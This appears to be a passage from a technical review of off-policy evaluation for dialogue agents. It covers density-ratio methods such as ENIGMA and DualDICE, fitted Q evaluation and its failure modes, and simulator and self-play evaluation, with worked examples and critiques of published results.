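ENIGMA estimated each agent's score using only the conversations of the other agents in that agent's group. This is hard for simple methods such as averaging the logged scores. Every booking agent had 100 conversations, so the better the omitted agent was, the lower the average score of the rest, and averaging would have ranked the 24 agents in exactly the reverse order.

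The comparison method was self-play evaluation, in which a model replaces the user. The table gives correlations between estimated and actual average scores, averaged over the three booking scores or the ten chit-chat measures. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line.

| Test | ENIGMA, Pearson | ENIGMA, Spearman | Self-play, Pearson | Self-play, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
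| Booking, all 24 agents | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Booking, good agents only | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Chit-chat, all 29 agents | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Chit-chat, half of the log | 0.91 | 0.78 | – | – |
| Chit-chat, a tenth of the log | 0.73 | 0.52 | – | – |
| Chit-chat, near-copies removed | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

BLEU, which counts the word sequences a reply shares with a reference answer, was useless for booking, where its average Pearson correlation was −0.04. On chit-chat it reached 0.41.

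The row for good agents is probably the most relevant to developers, who rarely need help identifying very bad systems. It includes only agents that scored above 0.5 for flights, 0.7 for status and 0.65 overall. Among these agents, self-play's correlation fell by half, and for the flight score it fell to 0.10, while ENIGMA's was still 0.86. Some of self-play's apparent success with all 24 agents therefore came from separating the very bad agents from the rest.

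With a tenth of the chit-chat log, about nine conversations per agent, ENIGMA still had a higher average correlation than self-play had with the full log. Jiang and colleagues emphasise this result in the main text, but in the appendix they describe the estimates from the small log as "very inaccurate". Pearson correlations for individual measures ranged from 0.45 to 0.93.

The last row gives the result of a harder test, which addresses an important weakness of the main one. Some of the chit-chat agents differed only slightly in word choice, so leaving one out could still leave almost identical conversations in the log. For the harder test, the researchers removed every conversation in which the target agent would have written nearly the same reply (an edit distance of at most 15) at every turn. They did not remove whole agents, so related ones could remain, but the average Pearson correlation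 still fell from 0.97 to 0.65.

Jiang and colleagues did not repeat this test on the booking agents, because the agents mostly used template replies. Removing the overlap would have deleted most conversations about cancellations, for example, and the researchers note that ENIGMA could not make a reasonable estimate from such an incomplete log. The customers' messages also varied little, because the software offered them ready-made ones, although they could write their own. The correlation of 0.96 therefore comes from a setting with unusually good coverage.

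The researchers chose such logs deliberately. The original AirDialog conversations were between people, and the sellers almost always booked the right ticket. Conversations like these are of little use for evaluating an agent that makes mistakes, because they don't show how customers respond to mistakes or score the result. A company that wants to replace human staff with a chatbot would have the same problem, and would first need rated conversations between customers and similar chatbots.

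A high correlation also doesn't mean that the estimated scores are accurate. In chit-chat, the errors were larger for agents with unusually high or low ratings, probably because the log contained few conversations rated that high or low. ENIGMA's estimate is self-normalised, so it can approach the highest score in the log only if the top-rated conversations get most of the weight. ENIGMA is therefore likely to underrate an agent that is much better than its predecessors.

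### The Google Assistant study

In *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning*, Deborah Cohen and colleagues at Google report a test closer to a commercial release. Their chatbot talked about animals with Google Assistant users. At each step, several programs proposed sentences, such as a fact, a quiz question or an offer to play an animal's sound, and the policy chose one.

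A dozen evaluators had held about 20,000 conversations with earlier versions and rated individual sentences from −3 to 7. The researchers used these ratings as rewards to train new policies by Q-learning, which learns to predict the future reward of each choice. Some of these policies chose among the proposed sentences during training, and others searched a continuous space of sentence embeddings. Some had a penalty that kept them closer to the logging policy. Each used either a recurrent network or a transformer to represent the conversation.

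Before the release, Cohen and colleagues estimated the policies' values with DualDICE. They knew the logging policy but chose the version that doesn't need its probabilities, because the policy was nearly deterministic and ratios based on those probabilities would have varied greatly. Evaluators then rated 200 new conversations with each policy, without knowing which one they were talking to. In December 2021 and January 2022, the researchers also tested most of the policies on real users.

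| Representation | Training | DualDICE estimate | Evaluators' rating | Change in live conversation length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Q-learning with penalty | 5.51 | 6.48 | +3.6% |
| Recurrent | Continuous Q-learning | 5.49 | 6.04 | +14% |
| Recurrent | Supervised | 5.28 | 5.75 | – |
| Recurrent | Q-learning | 5.13 | 5.17 | +30% |
| Transformer | Continuous Q-learning | 4.91 | 5.86 | +18% |
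| Transformer | Continuous Q-learning with penalty | 4.78 | 5.46 | +8.9% |
| Transformer | Q-learning | 4.76 | 5.71 | +23% |
| Transformer | Q-learning with penalty | 4.73 | 5.58 | +19% |
| Transformer | Supervised | 4.55 | 5.67 | baseline |
| Trained end to end | Q-learning with penalty | none | 6.53 | −0.7% |

The DualDICE estimates are based on ratings of single sentences, while the evaluators rated whole conversations, so only the policy rankings are comparable. Among the nine policies with both estimates and evaluator ratings, the top two were the same in both rankings. The rank correlation across all nine is 0.60.

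DualDICE ranked the four recurrent policies in the same order as the evaluators did, which would happen by chance one time in 24. For the five transformer policies, the rank correlation with the evaluators was only 0.30, but the evaluators' ratings of these policies were so close that the true order is uncertain.

DualDICE also ranked every recurrent policy above every transformer policy, but the evaluators rated one recurrent policy lowest. Cohen and colleagues used a different logging policy for each group, and they suspect that errors in approximating $\nu$ explain part of the gap. Estimates that depend on different logs and encoders may not be comparable across groups, even when they are useful within each group.

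DualDICE could not evaluate the policy trained end to end, which the evaluators rated highest. For the other policies, DualDICE took embeddings from a fixed encoder as input. The end-to-end policy learned its encoder together with its choices, and extending DualDICE to it would have required a much more complex function.

Real users disagreed with the evaluators. The end-to-end policy did worst in the live test, with 27% more explicit negative feedback than the baseline. The policy the evaluators had rated lowest had the longest conversations, 32% more positive feedback and 18% less negative feedback, and Google deployed it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the evaluators judged replies more short-sightedly than users did and may have continued conversations that users would have abandoned.

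For the eight policies with both figures, the rank correlation between the DualDICE estimates and live conversation length is 0.02. For the evaluators' ratings it is −0.40. Length is only one measure of success, and the policy that DualDICE ranked first had the largest increase in positive feedback, at 42%. But DualDICE was estimating how evaluators would rate the new policies, so even perfect density ratios could not have corrected for differences between evaluators and users.

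### Tests with current language models

No one appears to have repeated either study with current language models and human users. Liu and colleagues come closest in one respect, because in 2026 they compared estimates with actual results for language-model agents. Their agents shopped on a simulated website, answered questions and completed tasks in text-based worlds, all without human users. None of the five established estimators they compared was a density-ratio method. Ozolcer and Bae studied health coaching with real users but evaluated single turns, and Xiang and colleagues evaluate single responses to prompts.

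The results with older chatbots may not carry over to current models, which can write much longer replies, so near-copies of whole conversations will be rare. ENIGMA's test without near-copies is therefore probably a better guide than its main results, but even that test used short messages from similar agents. Long conversations would also need an encoder that accepts more text than RoBERTa. Chen and colleagues list estimating ratios for whole turns when the user's behaviour is unknown among the field's open problems.

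## Can a value function fitted to logs score a policy that never ran?

An estimator can predict how well the target policy would do from any point in a conversation, instead of reweighting logged conversations. These predictions form a Q-function, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which is the average return from state $s$ onwards if the system gives reply $a$ and the target policy generates every later reply. The doubly robust estimator also needs these predictions, and fitted Q evaluation is the usual way to get them.

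### Fitted Q evaluation

A model can't learn $Q^\pi$ directly from logged returns, because the logging policy wrote the rest of each conversation. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, proposed learning it one turn at a time. Their method starts from an arbitrary function $Q_0$, such as zero everywhere. Each iteration $k$ then calculates a target for every logged turn,

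$$y_i = r_i + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s'_i)\, Q_{k-1}(s'_i, a') ,$$

where $s'_i$ is the state that followed. At the last turn of a conversation, the target is just the reward. An ordinary regression fits the next function to these targets:

$$Q_k = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal F} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(f(s_i,a_i) - y_i\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the set of functions that the model can represent. After $K$ iterations, the estimate is the average prediction over the $m$ logged opening messages:

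$$\hat V = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s_{1,j})\, Q_K(s_{1,j}, a) .$$

The method doesn't use the logging policy's probabilities. The target policy only has to supply the replies it would give in logged states, or a sample of them if it generates free text.

In the earlier example of the support assistant's 100 two-turn conversations, 60 of the 80 users who got a clarifying question then sent a clear message, as did 5 of the 20 who got an immediate answer. The other 35 users sent a vague one. Suppose the assistant answered all 65 clear messages, with a mean final score of 0.9. It answered 25 of the 35 vague ones, with a mean score of 0.2, and handed the other 10 users to a human colleague, with a mean score of 0.7. As before, the target policy asks a question first in 20% of conversations. At the second turn, it answers clear messages and hands over every user who sent a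 vague one. The final score is the only reward, and $\gamma = 1$.

In the first iteration, the second-turn targets are the final scores, so the regression learns 0.9 for answering a clear message, 0.2 for answering a vague one and 0.7 for handing over. The first-turn targets are all zero, because the first turn earns no reward and $Q_0$ is zero.

In the second iteration, the target for a first turn is the value of the user's next message under the target policy. This is 0.9 for a clear message and 0.7 for a vague one, even in the 25 conversations where the logged assistant answered a vague message and did badly. The regression averages these targets:

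$$Q_2(\text{ask}) = \frac{60 \times 0.9 + 20 \times 0.7}{80} = 0.85, \qquad Q_2(\text{answer}) = \frac{5 \times 0.9 + 15 \times 0.7}{20} = 0.75 .$$

The estimated value is $0.2 \times 0.85 + 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.77$, compared with a log average of 0.705. Further iterations don't change this estimate because the conversations have only two turns.

Fitted Q evaluation can combine parts of different conversations. Even if all ten handovers followed a clarifying question, it could still use them to estimate the value of a handover after an immediate answer. Importance sampling would need conversations that contain an immediate answer, a vague message and a handover, and would give each a weight of 14. To avoid that requirement, fitted Q evaluation again has to treat all vague messages alike, whatever came before them.

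### Replies that the log does not contain

If the logged assistant had never handed anyone over, no target would correct the model's prediction for a handover, but a neural network would still produce one. If it predicted 1.0 when the true value was 0.7, the second iteration would give 0.925 for asking and 0.975 for answering at once, and the estimated value would be 0.965 instead of 0.77. This second-turn error would also reverse the order of the two first-turn choices, even though the log has plenty of data on them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how such errors spread backwards and distort other estimates.

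*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls this extrapolation error and points out that reweighting the regression cannot remove it if the log contains nothing like the replies being scored. The error can go in either direction, but an algorithm that picks the reply with the highest predicted value tends to pick an overestimate. If eight replies were equally good and each prediction had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest prediction would be about 1.4 too high on average.

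In one experiment, two agents learned to control a simulated one-legged robot from the same data. One agent collected the data as it learned, and the other, which only learned from it, did worse in every trial. When an agent learned from a million steps by an expert, it soon chose actions the expert had not taken, and its value estimates diverged.

Those agents picked the highest prediction in every update, whereas fitted Q evaluation scores a fixed policy. But the developers may have trained that policy on the same log by picking high predictions. The policy would then favour moves that look better in the log than they are, and an evaluator fitted to that log would probably overrate them too.

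*Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025), a study of treatment policies for ventilated patients, guards against this by first keeping only the 10% of saved policy versions whose actions best match the data. It then picks the one with the highest fitted value. This screening excludes good policies whose actions differ too much from the data.

### Bellman completeness

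Fitted Q evaluation can also fail when the log covers everything the target policy does. Its standard guarantees need more than realizability, the condition that the model can represent the true function $Q^\pi$. They also need Bellman completeness. For every function $f$ in $\mathcal F$, the set must also contain

$$(\mathcal T^\pi f)(s,a) = \mathbb E\Bigl[\,r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, f(s',a') \,\Big|\, s,a\Bigr] .$$

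This is the average regression target when $f$ is the previous guess. Completeness means the model can fit the targets produced by any of its guesses, including bad ones.

A small example shows what can happen otherwise. Suppose a conversation has an early stage followed by a late stage that never ends. Every reward is zero, and $\gamma = 0.9$. A poor embedding represents the early stage as 1 and the late stage as 2, and the model predicts that the value is $\theta$ times that number. Setting $\theta = 0$ gives the correct value for both stages, so the problem is realizable.

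With $\theta = 1$, the predicted values are 1 for the early stage and 2 for the late stage. The next state is always the late stage, so the target for both stages is $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. No value of $\theta$ predicts 1.8 for both. If 90% of the logged turns come from the early stage, the best fit is $\theta = 1.52$, and every later iteration multiplies $\theta$ by 1.52. After ten iterations, $\theta$ is about 67 even though every reward in the log is zero, and collecting more conversations would not help.

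A larger model does not necessarily help, because its extra functions also produce targets that it must be able to represent. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that adding a single function can break completeness. They also prove that, even with good coverage and realizability, the number of examples any algorithm needs in the worst case can grow with the number of states. Their main theorem is about finding a good policy, but they explain that the argument extends to evaluating a policy.

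In *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) found large errors in ordinary simulated control tasks, so errors can be a problem even if the worst case is rare in practice. They fitted a linear Q-function to frozen features from neural networks trained on the same task. The log began with data from the target policy, a million examples in one case. Adding data from random or weaker policies made the estimates worse, even though the original examples were still there. Evaluation was stable only when the added data changed the overall mixture very little.

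None of these tasks involved text, but fitting a small model to frozen sentence embeddings uses much the same design. Wang and colleagues' features even came from the task itself, an advantage that a general-purpose encoder lacks.

### Doing without completeness

Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, trace the instability to the regression. Ordinary fitted Q evaluation gives every logged turn the same weight, so it fits best where the log has the most data. The Bellman update, however, reliably shrinks errors only when they are averaged over the states and replies that the target policy produces. Their solution is to multiply each squared error by a density ratio $w_i$:

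$$Q_k = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal F} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\bigl(f(s_i,a_i) - y_i\bigr)^2 .$$

In the two-stage example, these weights would reduce the early stage's share from 90% to 9%. Each iteration would then multiply $\theta$ by 0.92 instead of 1.52, so the estimate would approach the correct value of zero.

With exact weights, the method needs realizability and coverage but not completeness. The proof requires a discount factor below 1, so it doesn't directly cover conversations with an undiscounted final score. It also requires a convex set of functions, which rules out standard neural networks.

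The practical gain so far is modest. On a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, van der Laan and Kallus compared the two versions on 50 logs of 25,000 transitions each. Learned weights reduced the average error from 6.00 to 5.15 and improved the estimate for 44 of the 50 logs.

The DICE methods used to learn the weights have their own completeness requirements. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, a follow-up by van der Laan and Kallus (2026), presents a method that learns the ratios through repeated fitting and requires only that the model can represent the true ratio.

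For incomplete coverage, the follow-up also offers the option of counting rewards only until the target policy first takes an action the log does not support. If no reward is negative, this gives a lower bound on the policy's value. In the example without logged handovers, the target policy would receive a clear message in 35% of conversations and score 0.9 in each, so the bound would be $0.35 \times 0.9 = 0.315$. The true value was 0.77, so a developer relying on the bound might reject a good policy, but would not be misled by an invented score for handovers.

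Li and Jiang (2026), in *Q-MMR*, use value functions to find weights. Every logged turn gets its own weight, starting with the first turn and working forwards. At turn $t$, the method looks for weights that satisfy

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_{i,t}\, f(s_{i,t},a_{i,t}) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_{i,t-1} \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s_{i,t})\, f(s_{i,t},a)$$

for every function $f$ in $\mathcal F$. The left side uses the logged replies, and the right side uses the replies that the target policy would have given to the same messages. The estimate is the weighted sum of the logged rewards, divided by the number of conversations.

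In the original example with ten handovers, first-turn questions get a weight of 0.25 and immediate answers a weight of 4. At the second turn, answers to clear messages get 0.54, handovers get 6.5 and answers to vague messages get 0. The estimate is

$$\frac{65 \times 0.54 \times 0.9 + 10 \times 6.5 \times 0.7}{100} = 0.77 ,$$

the same as before. Li and Jiang prove that the two methods agree whenever the Q-function is a simple table or a linear model, provided that the log covers every entry or feature.

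Unlike the fitted values, the weights show that ten handovers determine 65% of the estimate and that the effective sample size is about 23. If the users in those ten handovers had given a mean score of 0.6 instead of 0.7, the estimate would have been 0.705.

Q-MMR requires only realizability. Its error bound has one term for any remaining mismatch in the equation above and another that grows with the size of the weights. Developers can calculate both from the log, and neither increases with the complexity of $\mathcal F$. But without completeness, the weights can grow exponentially with the number of turns, even with good coverage. The bound then becomes too wide to be useful, though developers can at least see that they shouldn't trust the estimate.

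### Critics as evaluators of booking systems

Reinforcement learning often trains a Q-function, called a critic, to improve a policy. Lubis and colleagues instead used critics as external evaluators of finished dialogue systems. They trained a separate critic for each system on MultiWOZ. The final reward was 1 if the dialogue succeeded and 0 otherwise.

Each critic is a recurrent network that reads the conversation, the user's goal and the system's reply. The system under test supplies only the current reply, and everything before it comes from the corpus, which avoids the mismatched histories of pseudo-dialogues. To keep the scores conservative, the critic makes each prediction several times with random parts of the network switched off and uses the lowest. A system's final score is the average prediction at the start of the test dialogues.

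The table compares these scores with the results of the user trial. LAVA+PLAS is a version of LAVA that the researchers trained with a critic on the same corpus.

| System | Critic's score | Users reporting success | Users' rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuGPT | 52.45 | 90.75% | 4.34 |
| LAVA+PLAS | 51.76 | 63.00% | 3.34 |
| HDSA | 49.00 | 55.25% | 3.09 |
| LAVA | 48.95 | 63.25% | 3.44 |

Critic scores correlated at 0.755 with users' success reports and 0.713 with their ratings, clearly better than the standard corpus success score, which correlated at −0.46 and −0.40. Success rates from a simulated user had even higher correlations, at 0.99 and 0.98.

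The critics' correlation, which Lubis and colleagues call strong, comes from only four systems. With so few systems, unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about a quarter of the time. The rank correlation is 0.4, because the critics ranked LAVA last and users ranked it second. Much of the agreement comes from AuGPT, which was far better than the other systems.

The critics also scored LAVA+PLAS 2.8 points higher than LAVA, a large gap on this scale, although users considered the two about equally good. We would expect this if critics trained on the same corpus share errors, because one critic would then overrate a policy that had learned to exploit the other's errors.

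The scores cannot serve as estimates of success rates, because they differ by at most 3.5 points across systems whose actual success rates differ by 35.5. One likely reason is that the people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ were usually competent, so the corpus contains few examples of how users react to a bad system. Lubis and colleagues suggest that developers could even assign a reward of 1 to every dialogue in a corpus of good conversations. But then no logged reply would lead to a bad outcome, and the critic would have little basis for telling a good system from a bad one.

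Sparse final rewards can cause other problems for value functions. When Jiang and colleagues tested ENIGMA against a method based on a Q-function, that method's estimates stayed at zero.

### A tutoring policy that seemed 58% better

*Learning Adaptive Tutor Policies for Conversational Language Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a Stanford student project by Bora, describes a suspicious estimate in unusual detail. The project used 503 logged tutoring episodes from a language-learning product, containing 10,222 tutor turns. The state was a 384-dimensional embedding of the last six turns, computed by MiniLM, a small frozen encoder. A keyword rule assigned each tutor turn to one of eight moves, such as asking a follow-up question, providing an example or correcting an error.

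The reward formula scored engagement. A tutor turn received −1 if the student did not reply and 1 if they did, plus 0.5 for each threshold of 5, 15 and 30 words that the reply reached. A reply of one or two words reduced the reward by 0.25, and the last turn of an episode that ended early lost an extra 1. The maximum reward per turn was therefore 2.5. The discount factor was 0.99.

Bora trained three policies to choose the next move. Behaviour cloning copies the logged tutors. Implicit Q-learning improves on them without searching for the move with the highest predicted value. Conservative Q-learning does search for that move, but its training lowers the predicted values of moves absent from the data. Fitted Q evaluation then scored these three policies and two simple ones. The margins are standard deviations over five training runs.

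| Policy | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| Random moves | 9.94 ± 1.12 |
| Behaviour cloning | 24.30 ± 0.98 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 24.72 ± 1.36 |
| Always ask a follow-up | 26.17 ± 0.69 |
| Logged tutors (actual return) | 26.55 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 41.97 ± 3.62 |

Conservative Q-learning appears to beat the tutors by 58%. Bora concludes that this gain is an evaluation error and gives three arguments, some more convincing than others.

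Bora's first argument, that the policy is too similar to the tutors to be 58% better, relies on a figure that compares only totals. About 11% of moves shifted, with follow-up questions falling from 73% of turns to 62% and examples rising from 14% to 22%. Two policies can ask equally many questions at completely different moments, so more than 11% of turns may have changed. Even if only 11% did, that would be about two turns per episode, and a couple of well-timed changes might save a lesson.

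The size of the gain is still hard to explain. With discounting, 11% of a 20-turn episode counts as about 2.0 full turns. If each of those turns went from no reply to a reply of 30 words or more, the direct gain would be 7.0, less than half of the 15.4 that the estimate implies. The rest would have to come from students being more engaged later or from longer lessons.

The second argument relies on a temperature setting, which controls how strongly the policy prefers the move with the highest predicted value. As the temperature fell from 5 to 0.1, the estimated value rose steadily from 22.34 to 42.34. At 0.1, the policy almost always chose the move with the highest predicted value. Bora is wrong to claim that a genuine gain "would not vary with a temperature parameter", because changing the temperature changes the policy, which can change its true value. If the predictions were accurate,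 following them more closely would improve the lessons. The rise in estimated value is therefore consistent with a real gain as well as a false one.

The third argument is a control experiment. The policy that always asks a follow-up is deterministic, but its estimated value is 26.17, close to the tutors' return. Determinism alone therefore does not inflate the estimates. Bora infers that the inflation comes from moves with little support in the data, which is plausible but goes beyond what the control shows. Examples were the tutors' second most common move, with 1,445 in the log, so they can lack support only in particular situations. The two policies also differ in that conservative Q-learning chose its moves by their predicted values. Bora does not report setting aside any episodes for the evaluation, so that policy and its evaluator may well have shared errors.

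We also don't know that 26.17 is accurate. If tutors ask a follow-up 73% of the time, independently at each turn, only about one 20-turn episode in 540 would consist entirely of follow-ups. The log probably contains few or no examples of how students respond to a whole lesson of follow-ups.

The limits of the reward formula provide a further check. An average episode has about 20 tutor turns, so even if every turn earned the maximum of 2.5, its return would be

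$$2.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{20}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 45.5 .$$

An estimate of 41.97 is possible, but for episodes of this length it requires a reward of about 2.3 per turn. The policy would earn that only if well over half of the students' replies had at least 30 words. In the log, replies averaged 17.6 words after a follow-up question and 8.9 after an example, the move that the policy started using more. The policy could also reach 41.97 with the tutors' reward of about 1.46 per turn if it kept students talking for 34 turns instead of 20.

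Bora repeated the experiment with a simpler reward of 1 for any reply and −1 for silence or an early end. The tutors earned 16.21, and the estimate for conservative Q-learning was 19.90. A 20-turn episode returns at most 18.2 under this formula, even if the student always replies. To reach 19.90, the average episode would have to last at least 22 turns with no silences. The state may have contributed to the problem, because an embedding of the last six turns does not record how long the lesson has lasted. The fitted values could then include rewards from turns past the usual end of a lesson.

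These calculations make a gain of 58% very unlikely, but the policy could still be better than the tutors. Nobody tried the policy with students. In such a trial, a language model would write the examples and questions, whereas human tutors wrote the logged ones, and the evaluation did not account for this change.

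## Can a learned simulator take the place of the user?

Fitted Q evaluation predicts the result of a conversation without producing one. Model-based evaluation produces whole conversations, with a model playing the user. Developers first train the model on the log to predict what a user will write after history $s$ and reply $a$. They then take an opening message from the log and let the target policy and the simulated user alternate until the conversation ends. A reward model scores the result. If $\hat\tau_m$ is the $m$-th simulated conversation and $R_\phi$ is the reward model, the estimate after $M$ conversations is

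$$\hat V = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} R_\phi(\hat\tau_m) .$$

In the two-turn support example, the simulator would learn that 75% of users send a clear message after a clarifying question and 25% after an immediate answer. The target policy asks first in 20% of conversations, so it would receive a clear message in $0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 35\%$ of them. The mean score is 0.9 for answering a clear message and 0.7 for handing over after a vague one, so the estimate is $0.35 \times 0.9 + 0.65 \times 0.7 = 0.77$, the same as before.

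Simulation needs no importance weights, because the target policy generates all of the assistant's replies. Developers can also reduce the sampling error by running more simulated conversations, but these add no information about users beyond what the simulator already contains. If the logged assistant never handed a user over to a human agent, the simulated reactions to a handover will be guesses, even though they read as fluently as the simulator's other messages.

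Many developers now prompt a general-purpose language model to play the user instead of training a simulator. The model's predictions of what a user would say then come from its pretraining. They may be reasonable, but developers cannot check them against the log where it has no similar conversations.

### How errors build up

Suppose that, after any history, the simulator's probability for any set of user messages is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. Over $T$ user messages, the average of a score between 0 and 1 can then be wrong by as much as

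$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^T .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the largest possible error is 0.05 after one message, 0.23 after five and 0.40 after ten. The actual error is usually smaller because unrelated errors partly cancel. But $\varepsilon$ may grow during the conversation, because one unrealistic message leads to histories unlike any in the log. Liu and colleagues add that a simulator writing one token at a time can go wrong within a message, since an early mistake changes everything after it.

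A simulator's errors do the most damage when they all run in the same direction. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the simulated user in τ-bench, a popular test of customer-service agents, stops only when its goal is satisfied. Suppose real users have a 5% chance of giving up at each turn. One policy takes ten turns and solves the problem for 90% of the users who stay, while another takes three turns and solves it for 80%. The slower policy has the higher success rate with simulated users who never leave (0.90 to 0.80), but the lower one with real users (0.54 to 0.69).

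### Self-play

Before language models could simulate a customer convincingly, researchers often used a second dialogue system as the conversation partner. The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) traces the idea to games such as Go, where one program can play both sides. The method needs some adaptation for dialogue because the two speakers have different roles, such as customer and ticket seller.

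Wei Wei and colleagues, who released the AirDialogue corpus in 2018, evaluated ticket-selling agents by having them talk to a model that simulated the customer. *Context-Aware Language Modeling for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) repeated this kind of test with a new simulated customer and 1,000 scenarios. In the new test, earlier agents succeeded more often than their developers had reported, sometimes by more than 8%. Because the agents were the same, success rates from different simulated customers are not comparable.

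*Reference-Centric Models for Grounded Collaborative Dialogue* (2021) tested two systems in a cooperative game, pairing each with a copy of itself and then with paid workers. Both systems did worse with people, but the one that did better in self-play also did better with the workers.

In *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019) used self-play to predict how people would rate chit-chat bots. They built 12 bots from three architectures, each in two versions and trained on two datasets, and collected 565 ratings from people who had talked to the bots. They fitted a linear regression to predict the quality rating from features of the conversation, such as sentiment, laughter, questions, word count and how close consecutive messages were in meaning. To score a bot, they fitted the regression without that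 bot's conversations, had it talk to itself in 100 ten-turn conversations, and averaged the predicted ratings.

The self-play scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.7 with people's quality ratings and above 0.8 with their empathy ratings, while earlier automatic metrics stayed below 0.5. However, the bots had learned from two datasets, film dialogue and Reddit, and people clearly preferred the Reddit bots. A variable that recorded only which dataset a bot had learned from would have a correlation of 0.83 with the bots' average quality ratings. The self-play scores may therefore have done little more than separate the Reddit bots from the film-dialogue bots.

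A bot talking to itself also never receives a message it would not have written. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that the metric may work partly because self-play keeps the conversation close to the training data. When ENIGMA's developers later used self-play to evaluate booking agents, the correlation between self-play scores and human scores fell by half once they left out the bad agents.

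### Predicting people's decisions with unfamiliar agents

A simulator is useful for evaluation only if it can predict how people will react to a policy they have not encountered. *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a mobile game. In each of ten rounds, a bot playing a travel agent sees seven scored reviews of a hotel and sends the player the text of one. The player decides whether to go to the hotel, and earns a point for choosing a good one or avoiding a bad one.

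The bots followed simple rules. One always sent the best review, while another sent it only if the player had accepted the previous hotel. The researchers trained models on 71,579 decisions by 210 players who had faced one set of six bots. They then used the models to predict 15,625 decisions by 35 other players who had faced six different bots.

To prepare the models for unfamiliar bots, the researchers added simulated players, who met bots drawn at random from 1,179 possible strategies. A simulated player sometimes trusted the bot based on recent rounds, sometimes judged the review's text and sometimes chose at random. To imitate learning, the player became more likely to simply make the right choice as the game went on.

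Adding the simulated players to the human data raised the accuracy of an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, from 82.6% to 83.6%. On hard cases, where 15 versions of the network had disagreed, accuracy rose from 53.7% to 60.8%. Without the learning component, the simulated players made no difference. A network trained only on simulated players reached 78.6%, so the simulation worked better as a supplement to human data than as a replacement for it.

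The task was also easier than simulating a conversation. The players' choice was always yes or no, and the hotels and reviews were the same in training and testing. The model's input included the real player's actions in all earlier rounds, so its mistakes could not accumulate. If its errors were independent, a model with 83.6% accuracy would predict all ten decisions correctly in 17% of games. Accurate probabilities are enough to estimate a policy's value, even if some individual predictions are wrong, but the study does not test whether complete simulated games give the right average.

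### ADWM

Liu and colleagues propose ADWM (autoregressive diffusion world model), which simulates complete interactions. It is for language-model agents that use websites, play text games or search for answers, so it simulates the agent's environment instead of a human user. Like SCOPE, it predicts vectors instead of text.

At each step, an encoder turns the current observation, such as a web page, into a vector called the latent state. An adapter converts this vector into a form that the target policy accepts as input, and the policy outputs an action as text. A diffusion model then generates the next latent state by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. Other parts of the model predict the reward and whether the episode has ended. If it hasn't, the loop repeats. The estimate is the average total reward over many simulated episodes.

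Because diffusion generates the whole observation at once, an early wrong word can't cause errors in the rest, although errors can still pass from one step to the next. The adapter uses the target model's internal embeddings, so the method doesn't work on models available only through an API.

Liu and colleagues train the encoder together with the rest of the system instead of using an off-the-shelf one, because two observations that differ only by a negation can be close together in semantic space yet lead to entirely different results. The same is true of the "it works now" and "it still doesn't work" messages. Part of the training has the system infer which action led from one latent state to the next, which encourages the encoder to keep details that affect the outcome.

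ADWM also steers its simulation towards observations after which the target policy would give its own later actions a high probability. This is hard to justify in theory, because what a website shows next depends on the agent's past actions, not on which policy will act later. Liu and colleagues derive the steering from the importance weight but leave out the logging policy's probabilities, which they treat as unknown. With the full weight and good coverage, the steering factor would equal 1 for every observation and have no effect. In practice the steering seemed to help, since removing it lowered the rank correlation on an online shopping task from 0.90 to 0.30, but this was a single run with five policies.

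The table compares estimated and actual rankings for ADWM, fitted Q evaluation and weighted importance sampling, another name for the self-normalised version.

| Task | Policies | ADWM | 95% interval for ADWM | Fitted Q | Weighted importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, question answering | 5 | 0.90 | 0.11 to 1.00 | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| ScienceWorld, text-based experiments | 5 | 0.82 | 0.00 to 1.00 | −0.21 | 0.97 |
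| ALFWorld, household text game, first agent | 5 | 0.67 | −0.91 to 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| ALFWorld, second agent | 5 | 0.80 | 0.11 to 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WebShop, online shopping | 5 | 0.90 | 0.11 to 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| HotpotQA, two agents combined | 10 | 0.81 | 0.23 to 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Mean | | 0.82 | | 0.10 | 0.48 |

The target policies differed greatly from the logging policies. The natural log of the importance weight for a whole trajectory reached a magnitude of 35, which corresponds to a ratio of about $10^{15}$. Weighted importance sampling nevertheless achieved correlations that matched or beat ADWM's on three tasks. Liu and colleagues dismiss those correlations as artefacts, because many weights were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, which created ties.

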